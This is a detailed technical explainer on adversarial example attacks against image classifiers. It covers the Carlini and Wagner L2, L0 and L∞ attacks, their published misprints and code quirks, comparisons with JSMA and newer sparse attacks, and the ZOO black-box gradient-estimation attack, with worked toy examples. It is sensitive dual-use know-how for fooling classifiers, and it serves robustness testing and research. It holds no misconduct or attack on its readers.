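With the f4 penalty, c = 1 and the squared L2 distance, the objective is about 0.06 at the boundary image and 0.5 at the original, so the boundary image is a much better solution. Plain gradient descent from the original never finds it, because after a tiny step the gradient of the distance term cancels that of the penalty term. The search reaches the boundary only once c exceeds about 56,000, and the penalty term's gradient there is then about two million times as large as the distance term's.

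The third row doesn't fit the explanation. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target is large at the original image and changes only by a factor of two on the way to the decision boundary. The misprints in f1 and f5 are relevant to this mismatch.

### Misprints in f1 and f5

The printed f1 has the wrong sign, so minimising it would raise the loss for the target class and push the image away from t. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2·F_t − 2, which is never positive because a probability can't exceed 1. Both formulas also appear this way in the conference version, Carlini (2017).

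The first version of the paper suggests how the errors arose. Its formulas described an untargeted attack and used the correct class, s, in place of the target:

- f1 = −(cross-entropy loss for s) + 1
- f5 = −log(2 − 2·F_s)

Both make sense in that setting, because minimising f1 makes the correct class less likely, and f5 reaches zero when the probability of the correct class falls to 0.5. When Carlini and Wagner rewrote the formulas for a chosen target, they seem to have kept the minus sign in f1 and converted f5 incorrectly. The later text still defines s as the correct class, although none of its seven formulas uses s.

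The obvious corrections are f1 = (loss for t) − 1 and f5 = −log(2·F_t). The cross-entropy loss for t is −log F_t, so the corrected formulas would differ only by a constant, which does not affect the gradient. The two penalties should therefore have produced the same distortions. In the best case they produced 2.46 and 1.97, so at least one correction probably doesn't match what Carlini and Wagner ran.

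Their explanation of the gradients fits the untargeted f1 much better. That penalty equals log F_s + 1, and its slope with respect to the correct class's logit is 1 − F_s. The slope is tiny when the classifier is confident and about one half at a boundary between two classes, which matches the reported 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹. However, f1 reached every chosen target in all three cases, which a penalty that only pushes away from the correct class could hardly have done.

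The published code doesn't resolve the question, because both *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), in a copy that another project changed slightly, and *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) contain only the logit-based penalty. The comparison is therefore good evidence for f6 over f2, f3 and f4, but weak evidence against using the target's cross-entropy loss. If f5 was really −log(2·F_t), cross-entropy came within 7 percent of f6 in every case.

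In their final evaluation on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner report mean L2 distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 for the finished attack, well below the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for f6 in the comparison of penalties. They don't explain the gap. The square roots of the f6 figures are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, so the comparison may have recorded squared distances, which the code also tracks during a run. If so, the differences between the penalties are smaller than they look.

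### The logit margin and κ

The finished attack uses f6 with one addition, the margin κ:

f(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

While another class has the highest logit, f is the amount by which the target's logit falls short of it. Once the target leads, f keeps falling as the lead grows, until the lead reaches κ and f stays at −κ. Only the distance term can then change the objective, so moving the image farther from the original would only increase it.

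Carlini's code writes the penalty as max(0, Z_other − Z_t + κ). This is the same function with the constant κ added, so it leads to the same solution. For an untargeted attack, the code swaps the two logits and uses the correct class in place of t.

A lead of κ in logits makes the target's probability exp(κ) times the runner-up's, or about 2.7 times at κ = 1. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments and raised it to make adversarial examples that transfer to other networks. With two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data, the transfer rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100 percent.

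The effect of κ depends on the scale of a model's logits, so the same value can act very differently on two models. Multiplying a network's logits by ten leaves its labels unchanged, but a lead of 1 then requires a lead of only 0.1 in the original logits. A very large κ can also make the attack fail on a vulnerable model, because the code rejects any image on which the target leads by less than κ, even if the classifier assigns that image to t.

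The attack also needs logits. If a tester passes it probabilities instead, f6 turns into f2, which succeeded in only 44 percent of average-case attacks. Carlini (2016) tells users to supply a model without its softmax. The L0 code stops with an error if the scores look like probabilities, but the copied L2 file has no such check.

### The attack on the two-pixel classifier

The two-pixel classifier has the logits A = 4·x1, B = 2·x2 − 0.5 and C = 2 − 4·x1. The attack starts from (0.5, 0.5) and aims for C. Let d1 and d2 be the changes to the two pixels. Class A leads at the start, and its lead over C is 2 + 8·d1. As long as A remains the strongest rival and still leads C, the attack with κ = 0 minimises:

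d1² + d2² + c·(2 + 8·d1)

The change to the second pixel, d2, affects only the distance, so its best value is 0. Setting the derivative with respect to d1 to zero gives 2·d1 + 8·c = 0, or d1 = −4c. A larger c therefore makes the first pixel darker, until A and C tie at d1 = −0.25, where c = 1/16. For any larger c, the solution stays at d1 = −0.25, because f has reached its minimum and further darkening would only add distance.

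| κ | c | d1 | Logits A, B, C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 1.68, 0.5, 0.32 | A |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 1.2, 0.5, 0.8 | A |
| 0 | 1/16 or more | −0.25 | 1, 0.5, 1 | A and C tie |
| 1 | 3/32 or more | −0.375 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | C |

The L2 distance at κ = 0 is 0.25, the smallest that reaches the boundary. In practice, the attack has to end slightly past the tie for the classifier to return C.

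With κ = 1, A's lead over C must fall from 2 to −1, so 2 + 8·d1 = −1 and d1 = −0.375. The extra margin makes the change 50 percent larger and raises the probability of C from 0.38 to 0.58. Class B now ties with A, so for κ above 1 the smallest change also darkens the second pixel. No valid image gives C a lead of more than 2, so at κ = 3 the code would report failure for every c.

### Keeping pixel values valid

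The values in the calculation above never came near the limits of 0 and 1, but in attacks on real images they often do. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep each value in this range.

**Projection** takes an ordinary step and then clips the image. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as gradient descent with momentum, because they do not account for how clipping changes the image.

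**Clipping inside the objective** lets the optimiser's values go out of range and clips them only when computing f. The optimiser then works smoothly, but it can get stuck. If it has pushed a value to 1.3, the classifier receives 1, and lowering the value to 1.2 doesn't change f. The gradient of f is therefore zero for that value, even if 0.9 would help the attack.

**A change of variables** replaces each pixel value with a new variable, w:

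x′ = ½·(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change w freely. In the two-pixel example, the attack moves the first pixel from w = 0, which corresponds to 0.5, to w ≈ −0.55, which corresponds to 0.25.

The choice mattered less than the choice of penalty. With f6, the mean distortions were:

| Method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
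|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

All nine success rates were 100 percent. Clipping inside the objective needed changes 12 to 24 percent larger than the change of variables did. Projection was slightly better than the change of variables in the average and worst cases, but Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables for the finished attack. It works with any optimiser, and they used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster.

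The change of variables would make w infinite for pure black and pure white pixels. The code avoids this by shrinking the pixel values by one part in two million before converting them. A white pixel then starts at w ≈ 7.6, where tanh is almost flat. At the default learning rate of 0.01, Adam usually moves w by no more than about 0.01 per step, so darkening the pixel from 1 to 0.99 takes around 530 steps. A run of 10,000 steps is long enough for this, but a run of 50 hardly changes the pixel. This matters most for MNIST, where most of each image is plain background.

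### Searching for the constant

Carlini and Wagner tested f6 on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, though the changes then grew larger. They recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70 percent of cases, the solution with this c was within 5 percent of the best found with any c, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent.

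The right value differs from image to image, so the attack must search for it. In the comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps of binary search and ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each. That makes 200,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 20 for the least-likely class attack at ε = 16. Most iterations bring little improvement, since in 92 percent of cases Adam came within 5 percent of the optimum in its first 1,000 iterations.

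Carlini's L2 code searches as follows, with a separate constant for each image:

1. Start with c = 0.001, the original image and a fresh copy of Adam.
2. Run up to 10,000 iterations. Whenever an image counts as a success and is closer to the original than any earlier one, save it.
3. If no value of c has worked yet, multiply c by 10. Otherwise, try the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
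4. Restart from the original image with the new c. After nine values of c, return the closest success.

On the two-pixel classifier, counting a tie as a success, the nine values would be:

| Step | c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Failure |
| 2 | 0.01 | Failure |
| 3 | 0.1 | Success |
| 4 | 0.055 | Failure |
| 5 | 0.0775 | Success |
| 6 | 0.0663 | Success |
| 7 | 0.0606 | Failure |
| 8 | 0.0634 | Success |
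| 9 | 0.0620 | Failure |

The search converges to 1/16, or 0.0625. Here the refinement after step 3 does not improve the result, since every c that works leads to the same image. On a deep network, refinement can find a closer image because the path of the optimization depends on c.

If the attack never succeeds on an image, the code returns an array of zeros, which is a uniform grey picture because the code's pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. A tester who only checks whether the classifier mislabels the returned images could count it as an adversarial example, so it's important to check the distortion and the target label as well.

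Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner describe running the attack from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of the paper, these restarts reduced distortion by 12 percent on average. The copied L2 file has no random restarts and always starts from the original image.

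Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, omits the search for c to save time. By default it uses c = 1 and 50 iterations, while Carlini's code allows up to 90,000. A value of c = 1 was reasonable for the MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner tested, but it may be far too small or too large for another model. A "C and W" result is therefore hard to judge unless the tester states the number of search steps for c, the iterations per step, the learning rate and κ.

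In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, Rony (2019) describes C and W as the state of the art for small L2 changes but considers it impractical for adversarial training because the full search needs so many iterations.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

The optimiser treats pixel brightness as continuous, although image files store whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round each value at the end. Rounding rarely affects an attack that allows large changes, such as the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1. It matters much more for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes and stops close to the decision boundary.

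In the two-pixel example, the attack lowers the first pixel to 0.25, which is 63.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding gives 64, or about 0.251. The logit of A is then 1.004 and that of C is 0.996, so the label reverts to A. Lowering the stored value to 63 restores label C but increases the L2 distance from 0.25 to about 0.253.

Carlini and Wagner repair examples damaged by rounding in much the same way, with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. The search never failed in their experiments, and they measured their success rates after rounding.

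Rounding is a bigger problem for larger images, because the same L2 distance can be spread over more values. A change with an L2 distance of 1, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, moves each value by just under half a level on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding would erase it. Real perturbations are less even, so some of the change would survive, but possibly not enough to keep the wrong label. The copied L2 file returns its images without rounding them. Anyone who uses it to measure robustness on real image files has to round the results, classify them again and repair any that no longer work.

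## The Carlini and Wagner attacks for few pixels and for small maximum change

The L2 attack works because the L2 distance changes smoothly as the pixels change, but the L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, does not. If an attack has darkened a pixel by 0.2, darkening it by 0.1 instead still counts as one changed pixel, so the derivative is zero. The count drops only when the pixel returns exactly to its original value, and then it drops abruptly. Gradient descent therefore has no useful gradient for reducing the L0 distance. Trying every set of pixels isn't possible either, since a 784-pixel MNIST image has about 10²³⁶ of them.

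The L∞ distance has a nonzero gradient only for the pixel with the largest change, which makes gradient descent inefficient. Carlini and Wagner avoid the difficulties of both the L0 and L∞ distances by solving a series of easier problems. Both attacks keep the penalty f and the constant c from the L2 attack.

### Removing pixels until the attack fails

The L0 attack begins with every pixel and removes those that contribute least:

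1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels, which gives a perturbation δ.
3. Compute the gradient g of the penalty f at the adversarial image, and multiply each pixel's entry by that pixel's change. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to the fall in f.
4. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the L2 attack fails, then return the last successful image.

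Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it produced L0 distances about 1.5 times as large. A pixel can change a lot and still have little effect on the logits.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a classifier takes an image of three pixels, which start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, and the target class trails the leading class by 1.4 − 3·d1 − 2·d2 − d3 logits, where d1, d2 and d3 are the changes to the pixels.

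| Round | Pixels allowed to change | Change found | Contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | Success, freeze pixel 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | (0.32, 0.22, 0) | 0.97, 0.43 | Success, freeze pixel 2 |
| 3 | 1 | At most (0.4, 0, 0) | At most 1.2 | Failure |

The attack returns the two-pixel change from round 2. But raising pixel 2 alone by just over 0.7 would also have worked, since it can rise by up to 0.8. The attack misses this solution because it stops at the first failure and never tries freezing pixel 1 instead. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as minimal but possibly not the smallest overall. In this example the set isn't minimal, because pixel 1 is unnecessary.

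### What the L0 code does differently

The paper's rule for choosing which pixel to freeze has a sign problem. Changing a useful pixel lowers f, so its product g·δ is negative. The paper selects the pixel with the lowest product, so the rule, taken literally, would freeze the most useful pixel first. Carlini's L0 code multiplies absolute values instead, as in the table above.

The code also takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term. Once the target class has a small lead, the gradient of f is zero, so the distance term alone usually determines the ranking. This differs from the rule in the paper, so someone who reimplements the attack from the paper may get different pixel counts.

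The code also handles colour images poorly, because it adds up a pixel's three colour changes before taking the absolute value, so changes in opposite directions cancel. A pixel whose red value rises by 0.2 and whose green value falls by 0.2 scores zero, and the code may freeze it early even if it matters. The version for the Hyperion speech toolkit by Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, avoids this by adding up the absolute changes.

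To save time, Carlini's code can freeze several pixels per round. It starts with the lowest-scoring pixel and stops after freezing one that scores above 0.01, or once it has frozen about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. With 100 changed pixels, the limit is three. Villalba notes in a comment that a threshold of 0.01 removes only one element at a time and is too slow for speech, so his version sets the threshold to half the highest score.

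### Doubling the constant and reusing the last solution

The L0 attack runs the inner search many times, so it chooses c more simply than the L2 attack does. It starts with a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it until the search succeeds or c passes a limit, such as 10¹⁰. When the search succeeds, c can be up to twice the smallest value that works. Bisection would get closer to that value.

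Carlini's code starts with c at 0.001 and ends the search if c reaches 2 million. It allows up to 1,000 iterations for each value of c and by default stops at the first success. The next round starts with the value that just worked, because a search with fewer pixels generally needs a larger c. In the three-pixel example, the smallest c that works rises from 0.2 in the first round to about 0.215 in the second.

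Each round also starts from the previous solution instead of the original image, which Carlini and Wagner call a warm start. After the attack freezes the third pixel in the example, the other two changes still reduce the target's deficit from 1.4 logits to 0.1, so the next search only has to close the remaining 0.1. With warm starts, the L0 attack takes about as long on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the L2 attack from a single starting point, but it remains much slower on ImageNet.

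### The saliency map attack

The main earlier L0 attack was the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) by Papernot and colleagues. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel value. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, while the Carlini and Wagner attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then shrinks that set.

At each step, JSMA considers every pair of pixels. It sums the pair's derivatives for the target class to get α, and for all the other classes to get β. Only pairs with a positive α and a negative β qualify, because changing them should raise the target and lower the rest. JSMA picks the pair with the largest −α·β and sets both pixels to an extreme value, 0 or 255. It repeats this until the classifier returns the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

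Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested JSMA with derivatives of the logits and with derivatives of the softmax probabilities. The table gives the mean number of pixels changed for the easiest, a random and the hardest wrong class:

| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
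|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, except for JSMA with logits on the hardest MNIST classes, where it succeeded 98 percent of the time. For a random target on MNIST, the new attack changed about 2 percent of the pixels, compared with 6 to 7 percent for JSMA. The new attack took 2 to 10 times as long as the researchers' sped-up version of JSMA.

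The MNIST figures are easier to interpret than the CIFAR-10 figures because JSMA counts each colour value separately, so one CIFAR-10 pixel can count as three changes. Carlini and Wagner say they evaluated JSMA counting both by colour value and by pixel, but they report only one set of figures. If JSMA's CIFAR-10 figures were divided by three, its mean would still be higher than the new attack's in all six cases, but by much less. For the hardest class with logits, JSMA's mean would be 50 and the new attack's 24.

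The researchers recorded JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as zero because they could not run it. Each image has 268,203 values, so searching all pairs would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per step. When they removed the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply. The new L0 attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images, changing a mean of 48 pixels for an untargeted attack, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class. The last figure is nearly 6 percent of the image's 89,401 pixels, so a successful L0 attack does not always make a sparse change.

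### Newer attacks that change fewer pixels

Finding the smallest possible set of pixels is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Newer attacks therefore use approximations too. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can use:

δ1²/(δ1² + σ) + δ2²/(δ2² + σ) + …, with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. On its own, the function leaves many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified and falls otherwise. The attack does not need to search for a constant c.

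Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other untargeted attacks, counting each colour value separately. Fast Minimum Norm is a quick gradient attack. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. The median numbers of changed values were:

| Model | Fast Minimum Norm | Brendel and Bethge | σ-zero |
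|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L1 attacks | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 58 | 31 | 23 |

The gain over Brendel and Bethge is small on some models, but σ-zero is much faster, taking 1.2 seconds per image on the ordinary ImageNet model compared with 232 seconds. The comparison did not include the Carlini and Wagner L0 attack. That attack's mean of 48 pixels on ImageNet can't be compared directly with the median of 5 values in this comparison, because the models and images differ.

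Other L0 attacks work within a fixed limit on the number of changed values. With a limit of 100 on the last model in the table, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8 percent of images. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), a form of projected gradient descent for sparse changes, reached 66.3 percent, and a random search called Sparse-RS reached 45.9 percent. Sparse-RS had the harder task because it does not use gradients. Sparse-PGD did slightly better than σ-zero on one CIFAR-10 model.

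*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines random search with gradients, using the gradient to suggest which pixels to add or drop and the loss to decide whether to accept each change. On models trained to resist sparse changes, Sparse-RS had left 35 to 61 percent of images unbroken, so a tester who used it alone could greatly overestimate robustness. The paper also finds that the contribution of a pixel already in use is often far more reliable than the predicted gain from a new one. This may help explain why Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, which removes pixels, worked better than JSMA, which adds them, although the two attacks also differed in other ways.

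### Why the plain maximum makes the search oscillate

For L∞, Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising c·f plus the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent gave very poor results because this distance term penalises only the largest change at each step.

Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty c·f pushes each change up at a rate of 0.4, and the distance term pushes the larger one down at a rate of 1. With a step size of 0.05, the larger change falls by 0.03 and the smaller rises by 0.02. The pixels then swap places, and the next step reverses most of the movement. A distance term that acts on every change above a threshold of 0.45 pushes both down together:

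| Step | Changes with the plain maximum | Changes with a threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.51 | 0.47, 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.44, 0.43 |

The problem gets worse with more pixels. On an Inception v3 input, the plain maximum would usually lower one value per step, while the penalty could raise thousands of others.

### Lowering the threshold

The L∞ attack uses a threshold, τ, that starts at 1 and falls in stages:

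1. Minimise c·f(x + δ) plus the total amount by which the pixel changes exceed τ.
2. If the search finds no adversarial example, double c and try again, up to a fixed limit.
3. If every change is below τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and repeat from step 1, starting from the latest solution. Otherwise, stop.

On the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, reaching class C requires lowering the first pixel by 0.25. The attack succeeds at τ ≈ 0.254 but fails at the next value, 0.229, so it stops with 0.254 as the final threshold. Steps of this size can leave the final threshold up to about 11 percent above the smallest possible change, even if every inner search works perfectly.

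The warm start also helps here, because each threshold is only slightly lower than the last. The attack takes about as long as the L2 attack from a single starting point, and its changes are about the same size as those from iterative sign steps.

The printed distance term sums (δ − τ)⁺, which penalises brightening a pixel but not darkening it. In the two-pixel example, the attack could turn the first pixel black, a change of −0.5, and still pass the test at every threshold. The term should use the absolute value, (|δ| − τ)⁺, as it does in two implementations by other developers: *attack_cw.py*, which builds on the Foolbox attack library, and the Hyperion version by Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*.

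Both programs also shorten the search by lowering τ to the largest actual change, if that is already smaller, before multiplying by 0.9. Without this step, going from 1 to 1/256, where both programs stop, would take 53 reductions. To choose c, Villalba doubles it as the paper describes, while *attack_cw.py* multiplies it by 10 until an attack succeeds and then bisects.

Neither program checks that every change is below τ before lowering τ again. With Villalba's default settings, a round ends as soon as the model misclassifies the image. Because of the warm start, this can happen almost immediately, and τ then falls while the perturbation barely shrinks. Testers should therefore measure the L∞ distance of the returned image instead of relying on the final τ.

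## The Zeroth Order Optimization attack, step by step

The Carlini and Wagner attacks need a model's logits and gradients, but many classifiers run in an app or behind a web service that returns only a probability for each class. In August 2017, Chen and colleagues introduced ZOO, which runs the L2 attack with those probabilities alone. ZOO computes the attack's penalty from the probabilities and estimates its gradient by comparing the model's outputs for almost identical images. *Prior Convictions* (2018), a later paper on black-box attacks, credits ZOO as the first to use this basic kind of estimate against a classifier.

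### The earlier route through a substitute model

Before ZOO, black-box attackers mostly relied on transfer from a substitute model trained to imitate the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a target that returned only labels:

1. Collect a small set of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target model and record its labels.
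3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that image's label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then attack the substitute.

The fourth step doubles the collection each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new inputs with random noise, but the substitute failed to learn from them.

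They tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier without revealing its design. The classifier was 94.97 percent accurate. A substitute trained from a starting set of 150 MNIST images was only 81.20 percent accurate, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples made on it. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72 percent. A substitute can therefore be useful without being an accurate copy. However, these attacks were untargeted and had a budget of ε = 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range.

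Chen and colleagues considered this approach impractical for Inception v3 because the substitute would need similar capacity and an enormous amount of training data. In their tests on small images, ZOO succeeded far more often than substitute attacks. Once trained, however, a substitute can produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries, while ZOO must start again with every image.

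### Recovering logit differences from probabilities

The C and W penalty is the target class's deficit in logits, with a floor at −κ. ZOO replaces each logit with the logarithm of the class's probability:

f(x′) = max(log F_other − log F_t, −κ)

As before, F_t is the target's probability and F_other is the highest probability among the other classes. The untargeted version swaps the two terms, as in C and W, and replaces t with the original class.

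For a softmax output, this is exactly the C and W penalty. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

log F_k = Z_k − log(exp(Z_1) + … + exp(Z_m))

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. This leaves log F_other − log F_t = Z_other − Z_t.

The two-pixel classifier gives classes A and C probabilities of about 0.7361 and 0.0996 for the image (0.5, 0.5). The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.306 and −2.306, which differ by 2, as do the two classes' logits, 2 and 0.

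Chen and colleagues justify the logarithm differently, pointing out that a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability and that the logarithm reduces this dominance while keeping the classes in the same order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, write out the cancellation line by line. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) notes that the cancelled term varies from image to image. An attacker can therefore recover the differences between logits exactly, but has to approximate the logits themselves. The paper does this accurately by using the fact that a model's logits average close to zero.

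Without the logarithm, the penalty would be f2, which often failed in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

The equality depends on what the service returns. If it divides the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, the differences shrink by the same factor, and a given κ requires a larger lead in the original logits. If it scores each class independently, the terms no longer cancel. A targeted attack also needs the target's probability from the start, which a service that reports only its five most likely classes will usually omit.

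### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

To estimate how the loss changes with pixel value i, ZOO raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

slope ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / (2h)

Here e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001 in all their experiments. The formula is exact for a straight line, and for a smooth curve its error shrinks with the square of h.

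Four queries give the full gradient of the penalty for the two-pixel classifier at (0.5, 0.5), with C as the target:

| Image sent | Probability of A | Probability of C | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5001, 0.5) | 0.73623 | 0.09956 | 2.0008 |
| (0.4999, 0.5) | 0.73602 | 0.09969 | 1.9992 |
| (0.5, 0.5001) | 0.73610 | 0.09962 | 2.0000 |
| (0.5, 0.4999) | 0.73615 | 0.09963 | 2.0000 |

The first pair differs by 0.0016, and dividing by 0.0002 gives a slope of 8. The second pair gives a slope of 0. The estimate (8, 0) matches the true gradient of the penalty, which is 8·x1 − 2 before differentiation. Changing the second pixel multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the difference between their logarithms stays at 2.

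With one more query, for the unchanged image, the attacker can also estimate the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes:

curvature ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − 2·f(x) + f(x − h·e_i)) / h²

That extra query is reused for every pixel value, so the attack still needs close to two queries per value. However, the curvature estimate is much more sensitive to numerical error than the slope estimate. An error of one ten-millionth in one of the two outer penalty values shifts the slope estimate by 0.0005 and the curvature estimate by 10.

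White-box attackers get the whole gradient from one backward pass. To estimate the full gradient for Inception v3, ZOO would need 536,406 queries, two for each of the 268,203 input values. A search with hundreds of full gradient steps would take hundreds of millions of queries.

### Updating 128 values at a time

ZOO avoids most of these queries by updating only some values in each step. This method, stochastic coordinate descent, picks a value at random, estimates its slope, and changes only that value. Chen and colleagues process 128 values together to use a graphics processor efficiently, so each iteration takes 256 queries.

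They tried two rules for the size of each change. The first is Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner used. For every pixel value, Adam keeps one running average of the slopes and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, multiplies the result by the step size, and subtracts this from the pixel value. On a value's first update, the division gives 1 or -1, so the value moves by the full step size however steep the slope is. This helps explain why rough estimates of the slope are good enough. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

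In the two-pixel example with c = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the first pixel takes about 25 updates to fall from 0.5 to the boundary at 0.25. Since the attack picks pixels at random, it will update the second pixel about as often, for a total of about 50 updates, or 100 queries.

The second rule is Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to estimate where the lowest point lies. For the two-pixel classifier with c = 0.05, the whole objective is d1² + d2² + 0.05·f. At the original image, its slope for the first pixel is 0.4 and its curvature is 2, so a full Newton step changes the pixel by −0.2, which is the best solution for that c. If the estimated curvature is zero or negative, the formula no longer locates a minimum, and ZOO takes an ordinary gradient step instead.

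Newton's method needs only one step here because the objective is a parabola until C catches up with A. On real networks, Adam was usually faster and found smaller changes. According to IBM's code page, *ZOO Attack*, Adam's advantage depends on well-tuned settings, and Newton's method is more stable close to the solution.

### Starting with a coarse perturbation

Updating even 128 values at a time is slow for a large image. To speed this up, the attack can search for a small noise image, such as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, and enlarge it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the original. The attacker then has only 3,072 numbers to choose. Each number controls a smooth patch of the enlarged noise, and the attacker can measure the effect of the whole patch with one pair of queries.

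Saving queries this way limits the changes an attacker can make. Suppose an attacker on the two-pixel classifier uses one number for both pixels, so they always change together. Estimating the slope now takes two queries instead of four. But to reach the boundary, both pixels must fall by 0.25, which increases the L2 distance from 0.25 to about 0.35. On harder images, the coarse search may find no adversarial example at all.

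Chen and colleagues therefore enlarge the search space during the attack. When the loss stops falling noticeably, the attack scales up the current noise image, for example from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64, and continues with more numbers to adjust. In the two-pixel example, the attacker would first darken both pixels together and then adjust them separately. The second pixel could return to 0.5, bringing the distance back down to 0.25.

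A larger space makes it more important to choose the right values to update. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners, so ZOO uses importance sampling, guided by the changes made so far. It divides the noise image into a grid of 8 by 8 regions, finds the largest change in each region, and samples values in proportion to it. If the largest change is 0.04 in one region and 0.01 in another, the attack picks values from the first four times as often. It does this separately for red, green and blue, and updates the proportions as it runs. It samples evenly while the space is still 32 by 32, so that it explores the whole image first.

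The last technique clears Adam's averages when the attack first succeeds. Once the target class takes the lead, at κ = 0, the penalty can fall no further and the attack should focus on reducing the distance. Chen and colleagues found that Adam instead kept pushing towards the target class. They suspect that its averages were out of date, because each value is updated so rarely. In a 128 by 128 space with even sampling, each value is updated once every 384 iterations on average. Clearing the averages lets the search respond to the distance straight away.

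### Turning a bagel into a grand piano

Chen and colleagues combined these techniques on one ImageNet picture chosen for its difficulty. Inception v3 labelled it a bagel with a probability of 97.0 percent, and an untargeted attack in the 32 by 32 space had already failed on it. They chose "grand piano" as the target, which had a probability of 0.0006 percent.

They fixed c at 10, because a search for the constant would have multiplied the cost, and ran 20,000 iterations with Adam. The search space grew twice:

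| Iterations | Size of noise image | Numbers to choose | Average updates per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 83 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 83 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 26 |

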